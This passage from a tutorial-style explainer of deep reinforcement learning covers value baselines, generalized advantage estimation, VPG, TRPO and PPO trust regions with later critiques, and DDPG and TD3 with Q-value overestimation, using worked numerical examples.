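The usual choice of baseline is the value function V(s), the expected return from that state under the policy. An action then gets a positive weight only if the return is higher than V(s). To see how much this helps, suppose a push to the right always leads to a return of 100 and a push to the left to 60. If the policy pushes right with probability 0.7 and left with probability 0.3, the value of the state is 88. The table gives the slope for the score of "right", as estimated from a single sample.

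| Subtracted from the return | Sample is a push right | Sample is a push left | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | +30 | −42 | 8.4 |
| the value, 88 | +3.6 | +19.6 | 8.4 |
| 72 | +8.4 | +8.4 | 8.4 |

All three rows have the same average, as the lemma implies. With nothing subtracted, an agent that samples a left push reinforces it, because even the worse action earned a positive return. Only the average over many samples favours pushing right. With the value subtracted, both possible samples move the policy toward pushing right, and their standard deviation falls from about 33 to 7.3. The agent therefore needs about one-twentieth as many samples for an equally precise estimate.

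The last row shows that the value function isn't always the best state baseline, since subtracting 72 removes the noise entirely in this example. The best baseline gives extra weight to the returns of actions with large derivatives, here the rare push to the left. Stanford's *Policy Gradients* course notes describe a learned value function as only a practical approximation to the statistically optimal choice. It is usually close enough. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) write in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* that weighting actions by their advantage gives almost the lowest possible variance.

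The advantage enters the formula in two steps. First, the Q-function can replace the reward-to-go. Another page of OpenAI's *Extra Material* proves this by averaging over everything that could happen after the action. By the Markov property, this average is exactly Q(s, a). Second, the lemma allows the program to subtract V(s) as a state baseline, and Q minus V is the advantage:

∇J(π) = E[ Σ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) A(sₜ, aₜ) ]

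VPG uses this version, which makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

### Generalized Advantage Estimation

Nobody knows the true advantage, so VPG has to estimate it. The package trains a second neural network to predict V and combines its predictions with the rewards that the agent actually received. The basic ingredient is the *temporal-difference residual*:

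δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

δₜ compares the network's prediction before the action with the reward plus the discounted prediction for the next state. If the predictions were perfect, δₜ would equal the advantage on average. With an imperfect network it is *biased*, meaning it contains an error that more data won't remove. The alternative is to add up the actual rewards to the end of the episode and subtract V(sₜ). Errors in the network then cause no bias, but the estimate has high variance because it includes the randomness of every later step.

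Schulman and colleagues regard bias as the more harmful of the two. High variance calls for more samples, whereas bias can stop an algorithm from converging even with unlimited samples, or lead it to a poor solution. Their method, Generalized Advantage Estimation (GAE), allows any compromise between the two extremes. It considers the estimates that use one actual reward before relying on the network, then two, then three and so on, and averages them with weights that shrink by a factor λ each time. This simplifies to

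Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

With λ = 0 only the first residual remains, and with λ = 1 the formula equals the discounted reward-to-go minus V(sₜ). Schulman and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is older than their work. They extended the analysis to cover a wider range of algorithms.

In the earlier example, the rewards were 1, 0 and 2, and with γ = 0.9 the discounted return was 2.62. Suppose the network predicts values of 2, 1 and 1 for the three states. The residuals are then −0.1, −0.1 and 1. With λ = 0, the first action gets an advantage of −0.1 and looks slightly worse than average, but only because the network's predictions don't yet account for the later reward of 2. With λ = 1, its advantage is 2.62 − 2 = 0.62, and with the package's default of λ = 0.97, it is about 0.57. In this episode, the higher values of λ correct the network's error. If the final reward of 2 had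 been rare luck, they would have given the first action undeserved credit.

Both γ and λ reduce the influence of distant rewards, but they introduce bias under different conditions. The paper assumes that the designer cares about the undiscounted return and uses γ only to reduce variance. A γ below 1 then introduces bias even if the value network is perfect, because it gives later rewards too little weight, while a λ below 1 introduces bias only when the network is wrong. This is probably why the best λ in the experiments was well below the best γ. Using γ this way also fits the common practice of optimizing the undiscounted return while discounting in the value estimates.

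The paper tested the method on a cart-pole and on simulated walking robots. On the cart-pole, the best results, averaged over 21 random seeds, came with γ between 0.96 and 0.99 and λ between 0.92 and 0.99. For a two-legged robot learning to walk, the best results, averaged over nine seeds, came with γ between 0.99 and 0.995 and λ between 0.96 and 0.99. After 1,000 updates, or 5.8 days of simulated time, the robot had a fast and stable gait. But when the robot had to get up off the ground, λ = 0.96 and λ = 1 did about equally well. Setting λ to 0 gave bad results, which the paper attributes to excessive bias.

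OpenAI's default of 0.97 lies inside both ranges. But Schulman and colleagues updated their policies with TRPO, a more careful method than VPG, so their results support this default for VPG only indirectly. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.97, the weight on each later residual shrinks by a factor of 0.96 per step. Residuals much more than 25 steps ahead therefore have little weight, and the agent relies on the value network for anything beyond that.

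### The training loop

VPG repeats four operations, and OpenAI calls each round an *epoch*:

1. Run the current policy and record the states, actions and rewards.
2. Compute the rewards-to-go, and use GAE with the current value network to estimate the advantages.
3. Take one gradient step on the policy.
4. Train the value network to predict the rewards-to-go, by reducing the mean squared error.

The agent then discards the data and starts again with the new policy. The package has these default settings:

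| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| Steps of experience per epoch | 4,000 |
| Epochs | 50 |
| Longest episode | 1,000 steps |
| Discount factor γ | 0.99 |
| GAE parameter λ | 0.97 |
| Learning rate of the policy | 0.0003 |
| Learning rate of the value network | 0.001 |
| Policy steps per epoch | 1 |
| Value-network steps per epoch | 80 |

A full run with these settings therefore uses 200,000 steps of experience but updates the policy only 50 times and the value network 4,000 times. In the cart-pole task, one epoch covers 200 episodes if the agent drops the pole after 20 steps, but only 20 episodes once it reaches the 200-step limit.

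Schulman and colleagues use an extreme case to explain why the policy step comes before the value-network steps. If the program trained the value network first, and the network fitted the latest batch so closely that every residual became zero, all the estimated advantages would also be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the batch. A looser fit would distort the advantages less, but it would still add bias.

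The pseudocode leaves out some details that affect how well the algorithm works. Spinning Up's *spinup.algos.vpg.vpg 源代码*, an early TensorFlow version in a Chinese-language copy of the documentation, contains two of them. When an epoch ends in the middle of an episode, the program adds the network's value estimate for the last state so it does not treat the interruption as a fall. It also normalizes the advantages in each batch by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. According to Stanford, this changes the scale of the gradient and can introduce small errors in finite samples, but it usually helps by keeping the updates to a reasonable size. Subtracting the mean resembles using a state baseline, as does the group baseline used with language models.

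The same early version contains a mistake that the lemma makes fairly harmless. The program saves each reward one step late, next to the action that follows it, so every action gets credit for one reward it could not have caused. By the lemma, this earlier reward doesn't change the expected gradient and only adds noise. The later rewards still count, but each is multiplied by an extra factor of 0.99. An agent trained with this code can still learn well, so a programmer who checked only the agent's scores could easily miss the error.

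VPG explores only by sampling actions from its stochastic policy, and according to OpenAI's *Vanilla Policy Gradient*, the policy usually becomes less random as training goes on. If the agent first finds a mediocre way to earn reward, it may stop trying alternatives before it finds a better one.

### A "loss" that does not measure performance

Neural-network libraries are built to minimize a *loss*, a number that expresses how badly a network is doing. To use them for the policy step, the programmer writes an expression whose gradient is the policy gradient with the sign reversed:

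loss = − average of [ log π(aₜ|sₜ) × weight ]

The weight can be the total return, the reward-to-go or the advantage. The code averages over steps, whereas the formulas above average over episodes, but this affects only the scale.

OpenAI takes care to warn readers about this number: "The loss function means nothing." In *supervised learning*, where a network learns from a fixed set of examples with known answers, the loss measures the errors that the programmer wants to reduce, so people trained in that field treat a falling loss as a good sign. The policy "loss" looks the same in the code and on a chart, but its data come from the policy itself and change whenever the parameters change. It also doesn't approximate the expected return, even on average. Only its gradient is meaningful, and only for the parameters that produced the data.

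The loss can be misleading because it can rise while the agent improves. Suppose an untrained cart-pole agent gives each push it makes a probability of 0.5 and lasts 20 steps. If the weights are total returns, its loss is −ln(0.5) × 20, or about 13.9. After training, it gives each push a probability of 0.9 and lasts 200 steps, so its loss is −ln(0.9) × 200, or about 21.1.

A falling loss can be just as misleading, so the number to watch during training is the average return. In the earlier example, a push to the left has an advantage of 60 − 88 = −28. Its contribution to the loss is 28 × log π, which is about −34 when the push has a probability of 0.3 and −129 when the probability is 0.01. The program can lower the loss without limit by making the push ever less likely. But the network uses the same parameters in every state, so a change that large may also make the agent push right when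 the pole leans left. OpenAI warns that performance will usually collapse if a program keeps minimizing the loss on one batch. Some researchers call this "overfitting", but OpenAI advises against taking the word literally, because the problem is not a failure to generalize to new data.

This is also why VPG takes 80 steps on the value network in each epoch but only one on the policy. The value network has an ordinary regression loss with targets that stay fixed for the epoch, so further steps can keep improving its fit. After a single policy step, the batch no longer comes from the current policy. Even that one step can damage the policy if it is too large, a problem TRPO and PPO address.

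## TRPO and PPO: limiting how far each update moves the policy

VPG's learning rate limits how far the parameters move in one step, but not how much the agent's behaviour changes. For example, a Gaussian policy for a robot joint might have one parameter that sets the average torque. If an update raises that parameter by 0.1 when the standard deviation σ is 1, the robot behaves almost as before, because the random noise is ten times as large as the change. If σ is 0.01, the new policy almost never picks a torque the old one would have picked. Policies usually become less random as they learn, so a step size that was safe at the start of training may be too large later.

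An oversized step is harder to recover from in on-policy reinforcement learning than in supervised learning, because the agent gathers its next batch of data with the damaged policy, while supervised training examples stay the same. If the cart-pole agent begins to push left in nearly every state, its next 4,000 steps consist of short episodes with hardly any pushes to the right, so it has little evidence that pushing right would be better. The course's page *Trust Region Policy Optimization* warns that a single bad step can ruin the policy. Large steps are therefore risky for VPG, so it needs more experience to learn. TRPO and PPO try to take the largest step that is still safe, and they measure its size by the change in the policy's action probabilities.

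### KL divergence

The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how far one probability distribution, P, lies from another, Q:

D_KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

The sum runs over all possible outcomes x. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose the cart-pole policy pushes right with probability 0.7 and left with probability 0.3 in some state, and an update changes these to 0.8 and 0.2. Then

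D_KL(new‖old) = 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.7) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.3) = 0.107 − 0.081 = 0.026

Swapping the two policies gives 0.028, so KL divergence is not a true distance, which would be the same in both directions. The course puts the new policy first, while *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015), which introduced TRPO, puts the old one first. The order hardly matters for small updates.

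KL divergence is more sensitive to changes in probabilities near 0 or 1. If the probability of a right push rises from 0.70 to 0.76, the divergence is 0.009. If it falls from 0.98 to 0.92, also a change of six points, the divergence is 0.053, because pushes to the left have become four times as common. For two Gaussian policies with the same σ, the divergence is the squared change in the mean divided by 2σ². The robot's update changes the parameter by 0.1 whether σ is 1 or 0.01, but the KL divergence is 0.005 in the first case and 50 in the second.

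### What TRPO maximizes, and under what limit

In theory, each TRPO update solves this problem:

maximize L(θₖ, θ) = E[ (π_θ(a|s) / π_θₖ(a|s)) × A(s, a) ], subject to mean D_KL ≤ δ

Here θₖ are the old parameters and θ the new ones. The average is over states and actions from the old policy, and A is the old policy's advantage. OpenAI calls L the *surrogate advantage* because it estimates, without running the new policy, how that policy would perform. The ratio gives more weight to actions that the new policy would take more often than the old one would. The limit δ, which the package sets to 0.01 by default, applies to the KL divergence averaged over the states that the old policy visited. The policies that satisfy this limit make up the *trust region*.

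In the VPG example with returns of 100 for a right push and 60 for a left push, the old probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 gave advantages of +12 and −28. If the new probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, the ratios are 1.143 and 0.667, so

L = 0.7 × 1.143 × 12 + 0.3 × 0.667 × (−28) = 9.6 − 5.6 = 4

The new policy's expected return is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 60 = 92, which is 4 more than the old policy's 88.

The estimate is exact only because this example contains a single decision. Over a whole episode, different pushes lead the cart to different states, whereas L still averages over the old ones. Schulman and his co-authors proved a limit on the resulting error. In terms of the discounted return J,

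J(new) ≥ J(old) + L/(1 − γ) − C × (largest D_KL in any state), with C = 4γM/(1 − γ)²

M is the largest absolute value of the advantage. If the policy doesn't change, the right-hand side equals J(old), so an update that raises the right-hand side must also raise the true return. An algorithm that maximized the right-hand side at every update would never make the policy worse.

This guarantee allows only updates that are too small to be practical. With γ = 0.99, C is 39,600 × M, so a KL divergence of 0.01 in just one state makes the penalty 396 × M, while L/(1 − γ) can never exceed 100 × M. Schulman and colleagues found it hard to choose a penalty coefficient that worked reliably, so they replaced the penalty with a fixed limit, δ, on the KL divergence. They limited the average across states instead of the largest value, since a separate constraint for every state would be impractical. Their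 proof also assumes exact advantages, which no agent has. The theorem therefore motivates TRPO but does not apply to it. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) proved a weaker guarantee for updates of this kind, which limits how much worse the policy can get, by an amount that depends on δ.

### How TRPO computes the step

The constrained problem is still hard to solve for a neural network, so TRPO replaces both parts with simpler functions that are accurate near the old parameters. These are Taylor approximations:

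L ≈ gᵀ(θ − θₖ)

mean D_KL ≈ ½ (θ − θₖ)ᵀ H (θ − θₖ)

The vector g is the gradient of L at the old parameters. It equals the ordinary policy gradient because ∇π/π is ∇log π. The approximation of the KL divergence has no linear term because the divergence is at its minimum when the two policies are the same. H is the *Hessian* of the divergence, the matrix of its second derivatives, and describes how quickly the policy's behaviour changes as the parameters move in each direction.

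The simplified problem has an exact solution:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + √(2δ / gᵀH⁻¹g) × H⁻¹g

The step follows H⁻¹g, which, compared with g, moves the parameters less in directions that change behaviour a lot and more in directions that change it little. The square root then makes the step just long enough to reach the KL limit.

In the example, the slope g for the score of "right" is 8.4, and H is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. With δ = 0.01, the formula raises the score by 0.31 and the probability of pushing right from 0.70 to 0.76. The actual KL divergence is 0.009, slightly under the limit. If the designer multiplied every reward by ten, g would be 84 and a plain gradient step would be ten times as long, but TRPO would still raise the score by 0.31.

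The algorithm up to this point is the *natural policy gradient*, an older method that the package's TRPO function can also run. The classic 2002 version multiplies H⁻¹g by a fixed number that the programmer chooses, so the KL divergence can vary between updates.

H has one row and one column for each parameter. The TRPO paper's network for Atari games had 33,500 parameters, so its H would have had more than a billion entries. TRPO avoids building or inverting this matrix with the *conjugate gradient* method, which finds H⁻¹g by solving Hx = g in a series of improving guesses. The method needs only the product of H with one vector at a time. A neural-network library can compute this *Hessian-vector product* by differentiating twice:

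Hx = ∇( (∇ mean D_KL)ᵀ x )

Multiplying the inner gradient by x gives a single number, and the gradient of that number is Hx. The package makes ten guesses by default. It also adds 0.1 × x to every product to keep the arithmetic stable, which is called damping.

The last part of TRPO is a *backtracking line search*, which guards against errors in the approximations. TRPO tries the full step and checks the actual KL divergence and surrogate advantage L. If the divergence exceeds δ or L is not positive, TRPO multiplies the step by 0.8 and tries again, for at most ten iterations. The divergence grows roughly with the square of the step, so one cut reduces a divergence of 0.012 to about 0.008. According to OpenAI, the full step usually passes, and when it doesn't, one cut is usually enough.

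Schulman and his co-authors wrote in 2015 that conjugate gradient and the line search together take only slightly more computation than the gradient. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), Schulman, Wolski and colleagues called TRPO relatively complicated and noted that it doesn't work with networks that contain random noise or that share parameters between the policy and the value function. For a student, the difficulty is mostly in the code, and TRPO is the only algorithm in the package without a PyTorch version.

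### PPO-Clip and PPO-Penalty

PPO tries to keep the policy close to the old one with ordinary gradient steps, so it needs neither H nor conjugate gradient. The package's PPO also reuses each batch for up to 80 policy steps, while VPG takes one step per batch.

OpenAI's *Proximal Policy Optimization* describes two variants. *PPO-Penalty* keeps the KL divergence in the objective, which becomes ratio × A − β × D_KL. After every update, the program doubles β if the divergence is more than 1.5 times a target value and halves β if it is less than the target divided by 1.5. This variant is closer to the theorem behind TRPO, and because the program adjusts β, the programmer doesn't have to find a single coefficient that works throughout training.

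*PPO-Clip*, the variant that OpenAI mainly used and the only one in the package, has no KL term. For a single state and action, its objective is

L = min( ratio × A, cap ), where the cap is (1 + ε)A if A ≥ 0 and (1 − ε)A if A < 0

The ratio is again the action's new probability divided by its old one, and ε is 0.2 by default. Four cases show what the minimum does:

| Advantage | Ratio | Ratio × advantage | Cap | Objective | Effect of the gradient |
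|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 1.5 | 3 | 2.4 | 2.4 | none |
| +2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.4 | 1 | makes the action more likely |
| −2 | 0.5 | −1 | −1.6 | −1.6 | none |
| −2 | 1.5 | −3 | −1.6 | −3 | makes the action less likely |

If an action has an advantage of +2 and a ratio of 1.5, it is better than average and the new policy takes it 50% more often than the old one did. The objective stops rising at a ratio of 1.2, so this sample no longer contributes to the gradient. The same happens when an action with an advantage of −2 has become half as likely.

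In the other two cases the policy has moved the wrong way, perhaps because a change that suited some states had side effects in others. For example, if the advantage is −2 and the ratio is 1.5, a bad action has become more likely. The objective is −3, below the cap of −1.6, so its gradient is nonzero and pushes the probability back down. If the program clipped the ratio at 1.2 without taking the minimum, this sample would have no gradient and the mistake could persist.

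The 2017 paper writes the objective differently. It clips the ratio to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, multiplies the result by A, and takes the smaller of this product and the unclipped one. The two forms always give the same value. According to OpenAI's page, the code uses the simplified form, but the PyTorch version uses the paper's form, which may confuse a student who compares the page with the code.

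### Why clipping does not bound the policy

Clipping removes the incentive to move further, but it doesn't stop the policy from moving or bring it back. At the start of an update every ratio is 1, so the first gradient is the same as without clipping. That gradient and the learning rate determine how far the first step moves the policy. If the step raises a good action's ratio to 3, that sample's gradient becomes zero, so its term does nothing to lower the ratio again.

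Samples also share the network's parameters. Once a sample has passed its cap, its own gradient is zero, but other samples continue to change the parameters, and its ratio may continue to rise. The objective doesn't penalize this. If an action with a positive advantage had an old probability of 0.01, new probabilities of 0.012 and 0.9 give the same objective value.

ε also doesn't correspond to a fixed KL divergence. In the two-action example, a ratio of 1.2 raises a probability from 0.70 to 0.84 and produces a divergence of 0.053, more than five times TRPO's default limit. The same ratio raises a probability of 0.01 to 0.012 and produces a divergence of only about 0.0002.

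OpenAI says that the new policy can still end up too far from the old one, and that different implementations use different tricks to prevent this. The package estimates the mean KL divergence before each of the 80 possible steps and stops early if the estimate is too high. OpenAI's *Source code for spinup.algos.pytorch.ppo.ppo* sets the threshold at 1.5 times a target of 0.01, or 0.015.

This is a looser safeguard than TRPO's line search, which checks a step before accepting it. PPO detects an excessive step only after taking it and doesn't undo it. The check is also approximate, because the program estimates the KL divergence by averaging log π_old − log π_new over the actions in the batch. This estimate can be negative, although a true KL divergence can't. The package records the estimate, the step at which training stopped, and the share of samples outside the clipping range, so a student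 can see how active each safeguard is.

### What the original papers found

The TRPO paper tested its method on a cart-pole and three simulated robots: a swimmer, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. It used δ = 0.01 throughout and averaged five runs of each algorithm. TRPO solved all four tasks. The natural policy gradient did well on the two easier ones but never learned to hop or walk forwards, even with the best of the step sizes tried. This is fairly good evidence for enforcing the KL limit at every update, since the main difference between the two methods was how they chose the step size. Limiting the largest KL divergence, a stricter constraint, was practical only on the cart-pole, where it led to somewhat slower learning.

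The Atari results are weaker. TRPO played seven games from raw images, with one run per game, and "Trust Region Policy Optimization" reports that scores varied substantially between runs. The version that learns from ordinary episodes, as the course's does, beat DeepMind's earlier deep Q-learning scores on four games, but on Breakout it scored 10.8 to deep Q-learning's 168.

For PPO, Schulman and his new co-authors compared different objectives on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three random seeds and one million steps of experience per run. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1, then averaged over all 21 runs. The table shows the best setting for each objective.

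| Objective | Best setting | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate with no limit | – | −0.39 |
| Clipping | ε = 0.2 | 0.82 |
| Penalty with adjustable β | target KL = 0.01 | 0.74 |
| Penalty with fixed β | β = 3 | 0.72 |

The results strongly support limiting the update in some way. Without a limit, the average score was worse than a random policy's, mainly because of a very low score on one task. It is much less clear that clipping is better than a penalty. Clipping scored only 0.76 with ε = 0.1 and 0.70 with ε = 0.3, so the choice of ε mattered about as much as the choice of method, and each task was run with only three seeds.

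On almost all of these tasks, PPO also did better than TRPO, several other methods, and a version of VPG with an adjustable step size. On 49 Atari games, PPO won 30 and ACER, a more complicated algorithm, won 18 when judged by average reward over the whole of training, which favors fast learning. When judged by the last 100 episodes, which reflect final performance, ACER won 28 and PPO won 19.

### Whether the trust regions work as described

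These comparisons from 2015 and 2017 show which programs scored higher, but not whether they did so for the reasons given. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues tested those reasons directly in *Are Deep Policy Gradient Algorithms Truly Policy Gradient Algorithms?* (2018), published the month OpenAI released the course. OpenAI put the paper on the course's reading list. They trained agents with TRPO, with the standard PPO code and with PPO-M, a stripped-down PPO that has the clipped objective but lacks extras such as reward scaling, which the package's PPO also omits. They measured how far each update moved the policy, mainly on Humanoid, a difficult simulated walking task.

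TRPO kept the mean KL divergence within its limit, even in states it had not used to compute the update. But the largest divergence in any state, which is the quantity in the theorem, was several orders of magnitude higher. The mean can stay small even when the policy changes a lot in one state. If an update leaves 99 out of 100 states unchanged, the mean can stay at 0.01 while the probability of a left push in the remaining state jumps from 0.30 to 0.96.

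With both versions of PPO, the largest ratio repeatedly exceeded the intended limit of 1 + ε. Full PPO still kept the mean KL divergence down, but PPO-M did not. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that clipping alone was not enough, and that one or more of full PPO's extras must have kept the new policy close to the old one. They also proved that the clipped objective either has the same single best solution as the unclipped one or has infinitely many best solutions, only one of which lies inside the trust region.

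Other parts of the theory also held up poorly in practice. With about 2,000 steps of experience per update, as in standard code, gradient estimates were often almost uncorrelated with the true gradient, which the researchers approximated from ten million steps. On the Walker2d task, the value network's predictions were off by about 50%. At 2,000 steps, the value network barely reduced the noise in the gradient, yet agents trained without it ended with rewards almost ten times lower. Late in training, a step that raised the surrogate often lowered the true reward. Using far more data largely fixed this for TRPO but not for PPO.

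The results come from a few simulated robots, so the effects may differ in size elsewhere. The results also don't apply directly to the package's PPO, which resembles PPO-M but adds the early stop. That stop should limit the mean KL divergence, which PPO-M failed to do, but it doesn't protect against a large policy change in a rarely visited state.

Later work supports the main criticism. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) also found that PPO neither strictly limits the ratio nor enforces a trust region, and proposed different clipping functions to do both. In a later paper, *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues found that code details accounted for most of PPO's advantage over TRPO in total reward. This suggests that PPO's early lead is weak evidence for clipping itself, and that a student who implements only the formula is unlikely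 to reproduce that lead.

Even so, PPO has remained popular. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) describes it as one of the most popular on-policy algorithms and treats the clipped objective as one option among many. *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) says PPO is much easier to implement than TRPO, which it describes as highly inefficient for large tasks. PPO is also widely used to fine-tune language models. *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)*, a documentation page for the fine-tuning library verl, refers readers to Spinning Up for the technical details.

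## DDPG, TD3 and SAC: learning from stored experience

VPG, TRPO and PPO discard each batch of experience after updating the policy. A simulator can easily replace the batch, but on a real robot every step takes time, and repeated falls eventually damage the machine. DDPG, TD3 and SAC store their experience and learn from the same step many times. They can do this because their Q-functions are trained to satisfy the Bellman equation.

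### The Bellman equation and old data

For the optimal Q-function, the Bellman equation is

Q*(s, a) = E[ r + γ max Q*(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is over every action a′ available there, and E is the average over the next states the environment might produce. An action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action.

No policy appears in this equation. Suppose a robot arm applied a torque a in state s last week, received a reward of 1 and ended up in state s′. That record is still good evidence about Q*(s, a), even if the arm's policy has changed completely, because the physics is the same.

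A program stores each step as (s, a, r, s′, d), where d is 1 if the episode ended in s′ and 0 otherwise. It then trains a network Q with parameters φ to reduce the mean-squared Bellman error:

L(φ) = average of [ Q(s, a) − ( r + γ(1 − d) max Q(s′, a′) ) ]²

The expression in round brackets is the *target*. The factor 1 − d removes the future value when there is no future.

A network with a small Bellman error can still produce a bad policy, partly because small errors add up. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) showed that such a network estimates the expected return minus the discounted sum of all future errors. If each step leaves an error of 0.1 in the same direction and γ is 0.99, the estimate can be wrong by 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10.

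Behaviour also depends on how the network ranks the actions, and a small error can reverse the ranking. If two actions are worth 100 and 99, and the network gives them 99.4 and 99.6, neither estimate is off by more than 0.6, but the agent picks the worse action every time. The program can measure the error only on steps it has recorded, while the maximum includes actions the agent may never have tried. OpenAI therefore says old data works only if the agent has enough experience from the high-reward parts of the environment. A falling Q loss is no better a sign of progress than VPG's policy loss.

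### DDPG: a policy that climbs the Q-function

The cart-pole task allows only two pushes, so the program can compute both Q-values and choose the push with the higher one. A robot's joint accepts any torque within a range, so the program would have to search for the best torque at every step. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, judged this too slow to be practical with large networks. Limiting each joint to a few settings doesn't help much, because an arm with seven joints has 3⁷ = 2,187 possible actions with three settings per joint and 78,125 with five.

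Their algorithm, Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), trains a second network to find the best action. This is a deterministic policy μ(s) with parameters θ. Researchers call the policy the *actor* and the Q-function the *critic*, and methods that train both are *actor-critic* methods. DDPG has one loss for each network:

Q loss: L(φ) = average of [ Q(s, a) − ( r + γ(1 − d) Q_targ(s′, μ_targ(s′)) ) ]²

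policy loss: L(θ) = − average of Q(s, μ(s))

The label "targ" marks slowly changing copies of the two networks. The policy's choice, μ_targ(s′), stands in for the maximum over actions.

To reduce the policy loss, the program holds the Q-function fixed and climbs it. Suppose that in some state Q(s, a) = 10 − (a − 0.5)² and the policy currently outputs a = 0.2. The slope of Q at that point is 0.6, so a slightly larger action would have a higher Q-value, and the update changes θ to move the output towards 0.5. The chain rule links the two networks:

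∇L(θ) = − average of [ slope of Q in the action × slope of the action in θ ]

VPG needed the log-derivative trick because it couldn't differentiate the environment. DDPG instead differentiates its own Q-network with respect to the action, which requires continuous actions. It therefore can't run on the cart-pole task, where the only actions are a fixed push to the left and a fixed push to the right.

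DDPG takes two more techniques from DQN. One is the *replay buffer*, a store of past steps that holds up to a million in the package. Each update uses 100 steps drawn at random. The usual training methods for neural networks assume independent examples, but consecutive steps resemble each other. Random draws from a large buffer come closer to being independent. The buffer's size may need tuning. OpenAI warns that a network trained only on the latest data will overfit to it and fail, while too much old experience may slow learning.

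By default, a run lasts 400,000 steps, with about one update per step. The buffer therefore never fills, and the program uses each step about 100 times on average. VPG uses each step for only one policy update.

*Target networks* deal with a problem in the Q loss. Without them, the target would contain the same parameters φ that the program is training, so every update would also move the value that the network is trying to match. DDPG computes the target from copies that lag behind, which it updates by *Polyak averaging*:

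φ_targ ← ρφ_targ + (1 − ρ)φ

The package sets ρ to 0.995. If a parameter jumped from 0 to 1 and stayed there, its copy would be at 0.005 after one update and would need about 138 updates to reach 0.5. The policy also has a lagging copy, and Lillicrap and colleagues needed both copies for stable training. The lag can slow learning, but they accepted this because results without target networks were very poor in many of their environments.

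DDPG's policy is deterministic, so it would never discover on its own that another action is better. To explore, DDPG adds random noise to its actions during training and removes it for tests. The original version used noise that drifts gradually, so that a limb pushes the same way for several steps. The package uses independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, because later results suggested that this simpler noise works just as well. It also picks completely random actions for the first 10,000 steps.

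The 2015 experiments covered more than 20 simulated tasks with a single set of hyperparameters, the settings a programmer chooses before training. Lillicrap and colleagues compared DDPG with a planner that had full access to the equations of the simulated physics. On many tasks, some of the five runs beat the planner, even when the agent learned from images. Results were weaker in a racing game, where the agent learned to complete a circuit in some runs but learned nothing sensible in others. DDPG's Q-values were accurate on simple tasks but less accurate on harder ones.

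### How overestimated Q-values break DDPG

Choosing the highest of several noisy estimates leads to overestimation, even if each estimate is right on average. If two actions are both worth 10, and each estimate is independently 9 or 11 with equal probability, the higher estimate is 11 in three cases out of four and averages 10.5. The Bellman equation then passes the excess back to the previous state, where another maximum adds to it. If every step adds 0.5 and γ is 0.99, the excess can grow to about 50.

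DDPG trains its policy to choose actions with higher Q-values, which has much the same effect as computing a maximum, because the policy moves towards whichever actions have overestimated values. Fujimoto and colleagues proved, under a few assumptions, that this makes the value estimates too high. They then measured the error on Hopper and Walker2d, the simulated one-legged and two-legged robots. DDPG's estimates, averaged over 10,000 states, were clearly higher than the actual returns from 1,000 episodes.

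The harm comes from a feedback loop. The Q-function overestimates the value of a bad action, the policy learns to choose it, and the inflated value feeds into the next targets, which inflates the estimates for other bad actions. New experience can correct an estimate, but by then the policy may be exploiting another error. OpenAI describes this as a common way for DDPG to fail, in which the Q-values begin to rise dramatically and the policy breaks because it exploits the Q-function's errors.

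### TD3's three remedies

Twin Delayed DDPG (TD3), the algorithm in the 2018 paper, makes three changes to DDPG. The most important is to train two Q-functions, Q₁ and Q₂, from different random starting points and use the smaller estimate in the target:

y = r + γ(1 − d) min( Q₁,targ(s′, a′), Q₂,targ(s′, a′) )

Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.99, the episode continues, and TD3's two networks value the next action at 10 and 8. TD3 uses the lower value, so the target is 1 + 0.99 × 8 = 8.92, and both networks learn to match it. If DDPG's single network had estimated 10, its target would have been 10.9.

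Fujimoto and colleagues first tried two milder ways to reduce overestimation. Double DQN, a standard correction for discrete actions, uses the main network and its lagging copy as two separate sources of value estimates. In an actor-critic method, the policy changes so slowly that the two networks hardly differ, so the overestimation remained. Training two policies with two Q-functions, each checked against the other, worked better but didn't eliminate overestimation, because both Q-functions learned from the same buffer and from each other's estimates.

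Taking the minimum creates the opposite bias. If two independent estimates of an action worth 10 are each equally likely to be 9 or 11, the smaller one averages 9.5. *CTD4* (2024), which combines several critics by a different method, notes this tendency to underestimate. Fujimoto and colleagues considered underestimation much less harmful than overestimation. Training moves the policy toward actions with inflated values, which spreads the errors, but away from actions with values that are too low. The agent may therefore neglect a good action for a while.

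TD3's second change is to update the policy and the target networks only once for every two updates of the Q-functions. The researchers based this on an experiment with Hopper. When they kept the policy fixed, the Q-values settled to similar levels with or without slow target networks. Fast-changing targets made the values diverge only when the policy was learning too. The divergence came from the policy and the Q-functions each adjusting to changes in the other, so TD3 delays policy updates until the Q-functions' errors have had time to shrink.

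The last change, *target policy smoothing*, adds noise to the action in the target:

a′ = μ_targ(s′) + ε

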